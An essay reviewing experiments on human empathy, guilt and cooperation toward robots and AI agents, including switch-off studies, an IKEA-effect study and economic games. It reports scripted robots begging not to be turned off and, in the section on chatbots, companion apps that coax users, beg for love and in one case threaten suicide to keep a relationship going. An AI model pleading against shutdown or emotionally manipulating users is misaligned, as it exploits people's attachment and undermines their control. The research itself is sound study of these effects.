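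The first reason sounds like empathic concern. One man wrote that fear is a strong emotion and that a good human doesn't want to cause it in anything or anyone. His answer also flatters him, and all the participants explained their decisions only after making them. Still, eight people mentioned pity in free-text answers, with no rating scale to suggest it, which is more convincing than a tick next to "compassionate".

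People can respect a wish without feeling pity. They leave a computer on when the screen warns them not to turn it off during an update, but they feel nothing for the computer. The robot's outburst combined a request with an expression of fear, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Testing a robot that calmly said it would prefer to stay on would help separate them.

Participants also disagreed about what the experimenter wanted. On a scale from 1 (a request to switch the robot off) to 5 (a free choice), their average answer was 2.9, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Hearing that the data were still being saved could have made some people reluctant to touch anything, but this doubt can't alone explain the 13 people who left the robot on, because participants with a silent robot heard the same announcement and all but one switched it off. The robot's objection may have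 added to the doubt by making some participants suspect a fault in the algorithm or guess that this was the real test.

Seven in ten people switched off a robot that had just told them it was frightened. Anyone who took the announcement as a free choice had nothing to lose by leaving the robot on, so a little pity should have been enough. The nearest human situation is perhaps a child who asks an adult to leave the light on. It would be surprising if seven in ten adults turned the light off, but nobody has made that comparison.

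### The functional robot that suddenly objected

People hesitated longest when the plea came from the functional robot. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the longest hesitation over the sociable robot, which had chatted with people before it pleaded. They suggest that the sociable robot's plea was no surprise because it had been talking about its feelings all along, whereas the functional robot's plea was its first sign of any emotion or will, and participants needed time to make sense of it.

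On this account, people delayed because they were puzzled rather than distressed. Other results support this. Participants liked the functional robot less, and those who liked the robot less reported less anxiety afterwards. People with a strong interest in technology also took longer to switch off the objecting robot, perhaps because they were curious what it would do next. If so, hesitation is a poor measure of empathy, and the 34.5 seconds in Eindhoven are also harder to interpret.

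The finding itself is shakier than the published *p*-value of 0.004 suggests. The times for the objecting functional robot had a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, larger than their average, compared with 4.6 seconds for the objecting social robot. Analysis of variance, the method the researchers used, assumes a similar spread in every group. A test without that assumption (Welch's), with 14 and 16 people, gives

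*t* = (14.36 − 6.19) / √(15.39² / 14 + 4.61² / 16) ≈ 1.9,

and a *p*-value of about 0.08. A few very slow people could have produced the whole difference. The times also leave out everyone who spared the robot, who were presumably the most reluctant of all.

Attitudes towards robots mattered too. People with very negative attitudes took about as long to switch off a robot that objected as one that stayed silent. By this measure, the robot's plea seems to have had little effect on them, although Reeves and Nass claimed that the media equation applies to everyone.

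### Against the experimenter's instruction

In their Hungarian study, *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (2024), Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi removed the ambiguity about what the experimenter wanted. They told 106 students at the start to switch Nao off after guiding it through a board of picture tiles. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

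The researchers report that 35 students (33%) did not turn the robot off, almost the same share as in Germany, even though these students had been explicitly told to. But they counted anyone who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't want to switch the robot off or didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured the undecided students that switching it off was safe and would not harm the robot, and everyone eventually did so. The 33% is therefore the share who stopped to object or ask, and the share who would have refused outright is probably lower. The study also had no comparison group with a silent robot, so some students might have asked for guidance even if the robot had said nothing.

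Whether the students had worked with the robot as equals, supervised it or only talked to it made no significant difference to their decision. Those who reported more tension after the plea were more likely to leave it on, and each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with about 31% lower odds of switching it off. This tension may reflect indecision as well as personal distress, because two of the four statements in the scale were about being unsure whether to switch the robot off and finding it hard to choose between the robot and the experimenter. People who had just stopped to ask what to do would naturally agree with those. Őrsi and colleagues also found this result after trying several statistical models, the largest of which had explained nothing significant.

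In a related experiment by Spatola (2019), a robot protested while a human asked for it to be switched off. People who believed that the mind is separate from the body were more likely to switch it off. If that result holds, people's response to a protesting robot probably isn't purely mindless, because it depends partly on their views about whether a machine could have a mind.

### A robot arm that asked for nothing

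People can dislike switching off a robot even when it doesn't plead with them. In *It was Tragic* (2025), Oberlender and Erel had 40 students in Israel sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned towards them, nodded and seemed to follow their work. The researcher then asked each student to press the power switch to keep the arm from overheating. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded into itself before shutting off.

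When the researchers asked the students to describe the experience, 17 of the 20 who saw the arm collapse used negative terms such as "dead", "dying" or "lifeless". Of the 20 who saw it fold up, 17 used neutral ones, such as "going to sleep". One student called the collapse tragic and "kind of sad", and another said the robot looked helpless.

It is hard to tell how much feeling lies behind such words, since people also say that a battery has died. The students who talked of death rated the arm as less lifelike than the others did (2.7 against 3.1 out of 5), which is unexpected if they felt they had just killed something. They gave these ratings after watching it go limp, though, which may have lowered the scores. A heavy arm that suddenly drops half a metre from someone's head is also startling in itself. But the interviews do contain expressions of sadness about the machine, and the only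 difference between the groups was a few seconds of movement, so the effect doesn't depend on speech, a face or a plea.

Neither this experiment nor the earlier ones had people switch off an ordinary appliance for comparison. Oberlender and Erel mention one study with a similar comparison, by Wieringa and colleagues (2023), in which participants felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an object that did not respond to them.

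### Chatbots that plead

Outside the laboratory, some chatbots now plead with their users. Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, describes a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into continuing conversations, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for their love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Hiniker calls such behaviour a deceptive design pattern, because it exploits people's impulse to look after a relationship for the benefit of the company that sells the product. With so few users, all already attached to a chatbot, the study can show that this happens but not how common it is or how often the pleading works. (When a company withdraws a companion, the user has no such decision to make.)

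*Moral Concern for AI* tested whether people would give up money to spare a chatbot. In each of three rounds of a game, 498 Americans could earn a small bonus by harming GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they refrained. On average, they took the bonus in 1.4 of the three rounds, so they gave it up slightly more than half the time, even though they generally doubted that AI systems can suffer. People who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy did more harm.

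Unlike most participants in the switch-off experiments, these people had to give up a small sum to be kind, which makes their restraint better evidence of concern. The link with psychopathy also suggests that this restraint is related to how people treat each other. Participants became less willing to harm the model in later rounds, so their restraint doesn't look like a novelty effect, which would probably have faded. But they may have been trying to avoid another unpleasant message rather than to spare the AI, and there was no comparison group playing the same game against a person.

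### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Sacrifice dilemmas let researchers compare how people treat robots and humans, which switching-off experiments can't do. Sari Nijssen of Radboud University, Markus Paulus of LMU Munich and their colleagues asked adults whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that was plainly a machine (LMU, *Robot saved, people take the hit*, 2019). Some scenarios included a story that presented the humanoid robot as compassionate, or as having its own thoughts and experiences.

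The more human the robot seemed, the less willing participants were to sacrifice it to save injured people. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Radboud's own account, reports that they also found the dilemma harder. According to LMU, many of those who had read about the robot's emotions were prepared to sacrifice the people instead.

The choice was hypothetical, though it appears to show far stronger concern for a robot than the switch-off experiments, where most people switched the robot off. LMU says "less likely" without giving percentages, so it is unclear how large the difference was or how close the most humanlike robot came to the human victim. Even with a human victim, people may refuse to sacrifice one for many because of a moral rule against using someone as a means, rather than out of empathy.

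The stories also tested something different from Reeves and Nass's claim that people respond socially to machines they know to be machines. Nijssen's participants read about a robot that, within the story, had feelings. Someone who accepts that premise and spares the robot is being consistent, like a reader who hopes a robot in a novel will survive. In the experiments with Nao, the only evidence that the robot was afraid was its own statement, and most people pressed the button anyway.

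## Empathy for a self-built robot and for a human partner, measured on the same scale

Switching off a robot has no equivalent for a person, but participants can answer the same questions about both. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, had 40 people rate their empathy for a LEGO robot dog and for another participant, before and after they built the dog. Most of the earlier experiments had no human comparison or took it from another study, whereas here the same people rated both within about an hour.

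The *IKEA effect* is people's tendency to value something more highly because they put it together themselves. Norton, Mochon and Ariely named it in 2012 after the company, whose customers assemble their own furniture. The effect seems to apply to robots. In an experiment by Sun and Sundar (2016), people who had set up a robot themselves rated it more positively, partly because they felt that it was theirs and that they had accomplished something. But people can be proud of something they built without feeling empathy for it. Tsumura and Yamada wanted to know whether building a robot also increases empathy for it.

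### Forty-five minutes with a LEGO dog

Participants worked in pairs at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, mostly with someone they didn't know. They watched a video of the finished robot, a dog 17 centimetres tall, and answered the first questionnaire. Half of the pairs built one dog together, while in the other half each partner built a separate dog in the same room. Assembly took about 45 minutes with the help of a video, and participants could talk as they worked. They then had about five minutes to check that the dog worked before answering the same questions again.

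The robot dog ran a fixed program and did not speak or respond to anyone. Tsumura and Yamada chose it so that conversation or displays of emotion could not explain a rise in empathy.

The questionnaire had 12 statements adapted from the IRI, six on affective empathy and six on cognitive empathy. Participants rated each from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 12 to 60. The two versions had the same wording, except that one referred to the "LEGO agent" and the other to the "co-participant".

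| | Robot, before → after | Person, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 items | 34.85 → 38.40 | 43.40 → 43.33 | 8.55 → 4.93 |
| Cognitive empathy | 16.58 → 18.93 | 21.58 → 21.43 | 5.00 → 2.50 |
| Affective empathy | 18.28 → 19.48 | 21.83 → 21.90 | 3.55 → 2.43 |

Empathy for the robot rose significantly (*p* = 0.012), while empathy for the other person hardly changed. The gap between them shrank by 42% but remained significant (*p* = 0.002). On this questionnaire, people reported less empathy for a robot they had just built than for a near-stranger. Tsumura and Yamada (2025) acknowledge in *IKEA effect and empathy for robots*, the journal version of the study, that this limits the media equation.

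With 40 participants, it is hard to say how much the gap really narrowed. The published test statistic (*F* = 5.99) gives a standard error of 3.625 / √5.99 ≈ 1.48 points, so the 95% confidence interval is

3.6 ± 2.02 × 1.48, or about 0.6 to 6.6 points.

Building the robot could have closed most of the gap or almost none of it. The analysis also treats the participants as 40 independent cases, although each pair shared a room and a conversation, and half of the pairs shared a robot. If partners influenced each other's answers, the real uncertainty is larger.

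Nobody mistreated the robot or the person, so the experiment can't show whether mistreating the robot would raise empathy as much as mistreating a person would.

### Taking the robot's perspective without feeling for it

Tsumura and Yamada conclude that building the robot increased cognitive empathy but not affective empathy. The gap in cognitive empathy narrowed significantly (*p* = 0.010), while the gap in affective empathy did not (*p* = 0.135). But affective empathy for the robot also rose, by 1.2 points compared with 2.35 for cognitive empathy, and they did not test whether the two increases differ.

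The published figures are enough to make that comparison. The gap narrowed by 2.50 points for cognitive empathy and 1.125 for affective empathy, a difference of 1.375. Dividing the square of each change by its *F*-value gives squared standard errors of 0.85 for the cognitive half, 0.54 for the affective half and 2.19 for the total. Because the total is the sum of the two halves, the squared standard error of the difference between them is

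2 × (0.85 + 0.54) − 2.19 ≈ 0.59,

and *t* = 1.375 / √0.59 ≈ 1.8, with a *p*-value of about 0.08. The data lean towards a larger effect on cognitive empathy but don't establish one.

The difference, if real, may have little to do with the robot's feelings. One cognitive item includes the phrase "imagine how that character sees things", and someone who has just attached a robot's neck and head may well do this by thinking about where its sensors point.

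### Would the scores have risen without building?

The experiment had no group that spent the same time with the robot without building it. Tsumura and Yamada attribute the whole rise in empathy for the robot to the IKEA effect, but several other things changed between the two questionnaires. Participants first rated a robot they had seen only on video, then rated it when it was moving in front of them. Their human partner was in the room both times, so part of the gap between robot and partner may have closed because the robot was now in the room too.

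Participants could also guess what the researchers expected, as viewers of the first Pleo videos could. Their ratings of the other person stayed stable, so they didn't just give higher answers the second time, but they may still have guessed what the researchers expected for the robot in particular.

In another experiment, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Agents facilitate one category of human empathy through task difficulty*, gave the same 12 items to 568 people before and after a short game on a grid of 16 squares, which they played with or against an on-screen character. Average empathy for the character fell from 38.4 to 37.3, so time with an agent and a second questionnaire don't automatically raise the score. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers suspected that the game was tedious, and an animated character in an online task is a poor substitute for a physical robot.

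The results also don't fit well with an explanation based on effort. People who built a whole dog alone did more of the work than those who shared one, but their empathy for it rose less, by 3.15 points compared with 3.95. The difference is far from significant, but effort would predict the opposite. Marsh and colleagues (2018) found that the amount of effort made no difference to the IKEA effect in five- and six-year-olds, and that a feeling of ownership could not fully explain the effect.

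A better experiment would give some participants a finished dog to examine for 45 minutes and have others build a LEGO object that doesn't move, such as a bridge. If people also scored higher on empathy for the bridge, the questionnaire would be measuring attachment to their own work.

The result is still worth comparing with that of Cross and her colleagues, whose students spent five days with a Cozmo robot and felt no closer to it afterwards. Perhaps building a robot increases empathy more than playing with one does. Neither experiment had the control group needed to test that, and the two used different measures.

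### Questions written for people

Asking people the same questions about a robot and a person does not guarantee that the answers mean the same thing. The empathy scores are comparable only if a given amount of feeling produces the same answers for both targets. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*, and 40 people are too few for a serious test of it.

Some of the statements fit a LEGO dog badly. One is about being moved by the character's story, but the dog has no story apart from its assembly. Another is about refusing to listen to what the character has to say, but the dog doesn't speak. A statement about looking at both "the character's position and the human position" makes sense for a robot but is odd for a human character.

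Many of the statements are also hypothetical, such as "If an emergency happens to the character, you would be anxious and restless." Participants have to predict their feelings in situations that never arise in the experiment. People have often seen others in trouble, but few have seen a robot in an emergency. A person who agrees that they "would not know what to do" if the robot were emotionally disturbed also gets a higher score for personal distress, even if they only mean that they can't repair robots.

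The scoring also makes the robot's average hard to interpret. The lowest point on the scale is labelled "not applicable", and three of the 12 statements are reverse-scored because agreeing with them indicates a lack of empathy. Someone who ticks 1 throughout because none of the statements fits a LEGO dog scores 9 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 24, and someone who ticks the middle option throughout scores 36. The robot's average before building was 34.85, so we shouldn't read it as moderate empathy for the robot. The change after building is easier to interpret than either average alone, since the same people rated the same ill-fitting statements both times.

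Tsumura and Yamada defend the adapted questionnaire by citing its internal consistency (Cronbach's α of 0.72 to 0.89), meaning that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. But items can be consistent without measuring empathy. They would also correlate if they all partly reflected how willing someone is to play along with the idea of a robot that has feelings.

When researchers let people answer in their own words, some reject the idea that they feel empathy for robots. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), most participants described some form of empathy for robots that dealt with polite and rude customers, but five said that empathy was the wrong word. Three of them had no feelings for the robots, and the other two said they understood the robots' behaviour rather than their feelings. A questionnaire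 that asks everyone to rate their empathy from 1 to 5 would not show this distinction.

### From empathy to acceptance

Tsumura and Yamada study empathy because they think it makes people more willing to accept agents in society. The LEGO experiment did not test this, since they report no measure of whether participants wanted to keep, use or work with the robot. Several of their other experiments did measure something similar.

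The best evidence for a link comes from Tsumura and Yamada (2021), in *Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy*. They asked 918 people to imagine that they and an agent were colleagues chatting at a café during a lunch break. In a silent three-minute video, an agent that looked like either a human or a robot spoke through on-screen text. It talked about its work, its hobby, or the weather and the local area.

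Empathy rose when the agent talked about its work and fell when it talked about its hobby or the weather. As with the LEGO dog, cognitive empathy rose significantly but affective empathy did not. About 80% of participants said they would lend the agent money after it talked about work, compared with 73% after it talked about its hobby and 70% after it talked about the weather.

That doesn't show that empathy made people willing to lend. Talking about work may have made the agent seem more like a real colleague, which could have raised both empathy and willingness to lend. The loan was imaginary, and seven in ten people were willing to lend money to an agent that had only made small talk, so many of them were probably going along with the story.

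The agent's appearance also affected lending. About 77% would lend to the human-looking agent and 71% to the robot (*p* = 0.049), but empathy for the two did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.21). The lending result is barely significant, so it is weak evidence on its own.

In the first version of the LEGO study, Tsumura and Yamada say they asked one extra question after the building to measure participants' "empathic response", the same purpose as the loan question in the café experiment. They don't report the answers, and the journal version leaves the question out. The answers might have shown whether building a robot makes people more willing to do something for it.

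In *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position*, Tsumura and Yamada (2024) showed 564 people a robot tutor that introduced itself by talking about one of six topics, such as its hobbies, money or its body. The topic affected people's empathy for the robot but not their trust in it. If empathy generally led to trust, we would expect some difference in trust, though a small change in empathy might have too little effect to detect.

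The game on the grid is another reason to doubt that every rise in empathy is a step towards acceptance. People who played a harder version scored higher on affective empathy afterwards, but when the researchers analysed its two parts separately, only personal distress was higher (9.2 against 8.7 on a scale from 3 to 15). A hard task may simply make people feel more anxious and helpless, so that they agree more with statements about not knowing what to do. It's unclear why that would make them want to work with the agent again. The researchers suggest that designers could adjust a task's difficulty to keep people from empathizing with an agent more than necessary.

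### Forgiving an agent's mistakes

*Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted by reaction* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023) tested people's acceptance of an agent that makes errors. In the study, 197 people entered their weekly schedule with the help of an on-screen robot. When they checked the result, the robot had always made the same errors. It had swapped their waking and sleeping times, Monday's schedule with Wednesday's, and Thursday's with Saturday's. The analysis included only people who noticed that the schedule was wrong.

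The robot responded to entries with gestures and comments for about half of the participants and stood still for the others. The researchers also let about half choose its colour and gave the rest a grey robot. Before and after the task, participants filled in the empathy questionnaire and rated from 1 to 5 whether they could forgive the agent for a mistake.

Neither the reactions nor the choice of colour affected empathy, but the researchers report that they did affect forgiveness. Among people who had not chosen a colour, those whose robot reacted were more forgiving (*p* = 0.018). Among people whose robot didn't react, those who had chosen a colour were somewhat more forgiving (*p* = 0.079). Combining the two brought no benefit, and the researchers think disappointment with the agent might be the reason. If the researchers are right, designers can make people more tolerant of an agent's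 errors without increasing their empathy for it.

The analysis does not support this conclusion. The forgiveness result combines ratings from before and after the task, but participants gave the first rating before they saw the robot react or picked a colour. Some of the differences already existed before the task. Among people whose robot was going to react, those who would later choose a colour averaged 2.66 and those who wouldn't averaged 2.84. After the task, the averages were 2.56 and 2.76, almost the same distance apart.

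The differences between the groups did not change significantly during the task (*p* = 0.90 for the combination of reactions and choice). They should have changed if reactions and choice together had affected people's willingness to forgive. Reactions alone came closest to a significant effect on the change in willingness (*p* = 0.09). The groups may have differed by chance from the start.

Average empathy across all participants did fall, from 37.8 to 34.8, and forgiveness fell too (*p* = 0.001). We would expect the two to fall together if empathy supports acceptance, but annoyance explains this equally well. A person who has typed in a whole week's plans and finds two pairs of days swapped has good reason to become less forgiving and less interested in the robot's point of view.

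No group in the experiment had a correct schedule, so it can't show how much of the fall in empathy was due to the mistakes. Empathy fell by three points here, compared with only about one in the grid game, where the agent made no such mistakes. That suggests the mistakes mattered, though comparing different tasks calls for caution. Participants' wish to use the agent again was about 2 out of 5 in every group.

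*Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023) found that people's trust varied less with an agent's successes and failures when the agent expressed empathy. Because the study concerned empathy expressed by the agent, it doesn't show that people who feel empathy for an agent are more willing to overlook its errors.

### An agent that finishes your work

Tsumura and Yamada (2025) measured empathy, trust and acceptance together in *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*. They gave 392 people 50 seconds to type 150 random letters, which nobody had managed in an earlier experiment. Some participants then read that a green on-screen agent had finished the rest for them. The others got only the number of letters they had typed and a few words of encouragement.

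People who had received help were more willing to work with the agent again than people who had not (3.75 against 3.42 out of 5, *p* < 0.001). They were also more willing to help it with its own typing (45 against 37 on a scale from 0 to 100, *p* = 0.013). But their empathy after the task was not significantly higher (*p* = 0.19). It had stayed level, while the other group's had dropped by less than a point.

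The researchers report in their abstract that the agent's help "significantly enhanced trust and empathy", which is right about trust but wrong about empathy. Trust rose considerably even without help, probably because participants had just watched the agents finish the same task quickly, but empathy did not rise with it.

Acceptance therefore increased with little or no increase in empathy. The obvious explanation is that people like working with something that does work for them. The greater willingness to return the favour is harder to explain that way, since few people would offer to help a useful appliance. It may reflect a habit of reciprocity, but participants only had to say how much they would help and didn't have to type another letter.

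Tsumura and Yamada suggest that wanting to continue working with an agent may itself be a form of empathic behaviour. That would make their premise, that empathy leads to acceptance, true by definition. To test it, researchers have to measure empathy and acceptance separately and allow that people may accept an agent for some other reason.

### People who dislike robots

If people who empathize more with agents also accept them more, a third factor could explain both. Someone who dislikes robots may report little empathy for one and also refuse to work with it. In 2006 and 2008, Nomura and his colleagues published experiments on how people behave towards robots, using questionnaires about negative attitudes and anxiety towards them. Tsumura and Yamada cite this work as evidence that some people do not accept agents, but they did not use such questionnaires in the experiments described here.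 They acknowledge that they did not measure participants' attitudes towards technology in the LEGO study.

In the experiment by Horstmann and her colleagues, a robot's plea not to be switched off seemed to have little effect on people with very negative attitudes toward robots. Building a robot might also have less effect on such people, or it might have more, because they have more dislike to overcome. An experiment on the scale of the café study could test these possibilities if it measured attitudes beforehand. It could also show whether empathy still predicts acceptance among people who dislike robots equally.

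Acceptance also depends on the agent's task. Filiz and colleagues (2023), cited by Tsumura and Yamada, found that people were more reluctant to rely on an algorithm when a decision had more serious consequences. A patient could feel sorry for a hospital robot and still not want it to choose their medicine.

Tsumura and Yamada describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept decisions from an AI teammate than from a human one, and trusted the AI's behaviour more. In the LEGO experiment, people had more empathy for the human than for the robot, before and after building it. If acceptance depended mainly on empathy, we would expect Zhang's participants to have accepted the human teammate's decisions more often.

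## Guilt and fairness in money games with machines

The loan to an agent in the café experiment was imaginary. In economic games, people play for real money and must give up some of it to help or punish a partner.

The games also make it easy to compare a machine with a person. Nobody has to fake an injury, and it doesn't matter that a robot's face is less expressive than an actress's, because the partner is usually just a series of moves on a screen. Researchers can keep the moves the same and change only what participants believe about who made them. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithm exploitation* that algorithms can get people to cooperate over repeated rounds, but cooperation collapses once people know they are playing with a machine.

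### Three games and the feelings that could change a choice

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. In the *trust game*, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for herself alone. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or "defect".

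| Situation | Participant's choice | Participant gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, after an offer of $2 out of $10 | Accept | $2 | $8 |
| | Reject | $0 | $0 |
| Trust game, after the partner has trusted the participant | Cooperate | 70 | 70 |
| | Defect | 100 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates | Cooperate | 70 | 70 |
| | Defect | 100 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, if the partner defects | Cooperate | 0 | 100 |
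| | Defect | 30 | 30 |

Someone who cares only about money accepts any offer and always defects. People may reject a low offer out of anger, and may cooperate out of concern for their partner or to avoid feeling guilty. The second player's choice in the trust game is the clearest evidence of concern or guilt, because she knows her partner has already trusted her, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma might defect just because she fears the other will.

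People may return a favour because of how they feel or because that is the rule, and their choices alone don't show which. So some researchers also ask participants how they feel about the outcome.

### Mean offers from people and computers

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, 2003), 19 people responded to offers to split $10 while in an fMRI scanner. They first met ten people who, they believed, would each make them one offer. They also received ten offers from a computer. The researchers had scripted the human offers, which were identical to the computer's. In each set, five offers were even splits, and the other five left the participant with $3, $2 or $1.

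Participants accepted every even split but rejected 47% of the $2 offers and 61% of the $1 offers from people. They rejected the same offers from the computer significantly less often. The published test statistics (χ² of 8.77 and 5.28, with 38 decisions per partner at each amount) imply rejection rates of about 16% and 34% for the computer. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these statistics suggest, because the test treats the 38 decisions as independent even though each participant made two of them.

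For the $1 offers, then, *M* is about 34 percentage points and *H* about 61. People respond to unfairness from a machine, though less strongly than to unfairness from a person. Their response to the machine is striking because rejecting a computer's offer costs them a dollar and punishes nobody. Reeves and Nass would expect this response. But the rounds came in random order, so someone who had just turned down $1 from a person might have turned down the computer's dollar to be consistent, or to protest against the experimenters.

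The anterior insula was more active after unfair offers from people than after the same offers from the computer, and participants with more activity there rejected more of the unfair human offers. Activity in this region is poor evidence of any particular emotion, as the experiments with robot victims showed. The link with rejection makes an emotional interpretation more plausible here, but the scans can't distinguish anger from, for instance, disgust.

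People do get angry at machines. In their review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) report that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. Yet people are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they suspect only the person of intending it. A stingy offer is more like discrimination than like a crash, because much of the insult comes from thinking that someone meant it.

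### Exploiting a partner that cooperates

Guilt is closer to empathy than anger is, because it concerns what the participant has done to the partner. In *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch reported that people gave more money to a human than to a computer. The titles of two later papers suggest an explanation: *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) and *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016). On this view, people mind getting less than a machine but don't mind getting more.

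People might also hold back because they expect a machine to be selfish. Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments to separate this mistrust from exploitation. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and told them whether their partner was another person or an AI. In the main experiments, participants also read that developers were designing the AI to weigh outcomes much as people do. Participants predicted what their partner would do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

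In the trust game, second players expected cooperation from the AI about as often as from a person (83% and 79%). But when their partner trusted them, 75% (55 of 73) cooperated with a person and only 34% (26 of 77) with the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 27 to 56 percentage points. Mistrust can't explain the gap, because these players already knew their partner had cooperated. Cooperation was also lower with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma (36% against 49%), again without a significant difference in what people expected.

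Participants took advantage of the machine when doing so earned them more points and otherwise cooperated, so they don't seem to have been motivated mainly by a desire to beat it. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but gets only 50 points instead of 100. If participants had mainly wanted to win, they should have defected more against the AI than against a person in this game too. But 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a person, which is not a significant difference.

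In the trust game, the first player may trust their partner only because they hope to gain, so Karpus and colleagues designed another game in which the partner takes a risk to benefit the participant and cannot earn more by doing so. Of the participants who received this kindness, 43% returned it when the partner was a person and 22% when it was an AI. Those who exploited the kind partner felt significantly less guilty if it was an AI (*p* = 0.0003).

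Similarly, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo report in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* that people doing paid work performed worse with robots than with other people, especially when the team shared its pay. They attribute the drop under team pay to a lack of altruism towards robots and to the lack of social pressure from them.

### What use is money to a machine?

A second player who cooperates with an AI gives up 30 points so that a machine can have 70 points it cannot spend. A kind person might well refuse, so keeping the points doesn't show that people have no feelings for machines.

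Most experiments don't address this objection. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) examined the instructions of 160 studies and found that 132 didn't tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They also cite a survey in which people rated, from 0 to 100, whether humans and machines need or desire money. Humans averaged 83 and machines 26.

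Karpus and colleagues made a first attempt to answer the objection in 2021 by telling some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution. Participants still exploited it in the trust game, though less clearly in another game, Chicken. However, many people who would never short-change a friend feel relaxed about short-changing an institution such as a bank.

Von Schenk and her co-authors tested the objection more thoroughly with 899 Americans. Each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the person choosing. In some versions, the partner had first made a kind or unkind move. The researchers paid out one of the 30 choices at random and varied who would receive the partner's share.

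| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | 29.9% |
| A machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| A machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine | Participants were not told | 14.5% |
| A machine | The machine "earned" it | 13.4% |
| A machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Even when nobody received the money, people chose the generous option 9.4% of the time, probably partly from confusion and a wish to look good to the experimenters. They chose it 20.5 percentage points more often with a human partner, 14 or 15 points more often with a machine playing for a human, and only 4 points more often when told that the machine itself earned the money. The increase for a machine playing for a human was therefore roughly 70% of the increase for a human partner.

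The researchers also estimated how much weight people gave to the partner's earnings. In their model, someone who is ahead values an outcome at

(1 − β) × own money + β × partner's money.

Such a person would give up β / (1 − β) pounds to raise the partner's earnings by one pound. With a human partner, β was 0.35, so the amount is a little over 50 pence. With a machine that had a human beneficiary, β was about 0.25, or just over 30 pence. With a machine that had no human beneficiary, it was practically zero. Von Schenk and colleagues link this to the claim that people don't feel guilty about exploiting machines, but they measured choices, not guilt. People also have no reason to feel guilty when they know that nobody has lost anything.

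Their evidence that people envy machines is weak. They found no difference in how people treated human and machine partners who were ahead of them. But people put almost no weight on the partner's money in either case (−0.07 for a human, −0.12 to 0.04 for the machines). That suggests they cared little about the earnings of anyone who was ahead, rather than that they envied humans and machines alike. Corgnet and colleagues report that people paid for their own output did not envy robots.

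Believing that nobody gets the machine's money can also be convenient. Among players who had received no information about the payoffs, 42% said afterwards that nobody received them, compared with 18% of 150 people who saw the same instructions but didn't play. Players who had kept most of the money apparently preferred to believe that they hadn't taken it from anyone.

The objection is a sound defence of people's kindness, but not of the media equation. Participants who keep the money because a machine can't spend it are treating the machine as a tool, apparently without the effort that Reeves and Nass thought this takes.

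### Partners that complain or talk

In most of these games, the machine appears only as a label with some points beside it. Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt and other people's disapproval help keep humans cooperating, and note that "a self-driving car cannot give us an angry look." But researchers can give machines a way to react. Karpus and colleagues describe an experiment by Whiting and colleagues in which a talking robot reached more efficient cooperation with people than people reached among themselves, though people still cooperated less with the robot than with each other.

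People who could earn a bonus by harming GPT-4o held back far more often than von Schenk's participants were generous to a machine when nobody received its money. Simulated suffering may therefore affect people who are unmoved by a machine's loss of points, but the stakes and tasks differed too much to measure that effect.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined what people consider appropriate when a language model plays the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much to give the other, on someone's behalf. The best-rated gift was the same size whether the model or a person gave it. This finding concerns how a model should treat others, and people could hold models to human standards without minding if someone cheats one. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation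 partners*, show that incentives can reduce the bias against partners whom people assume to be machines. Cooperation that depends on incentives is poor evidence of concern, though, because people may only be responding to the rewards.

### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the instructions, paid in yen and compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the earlier experiments.

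| Share who cooperated | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

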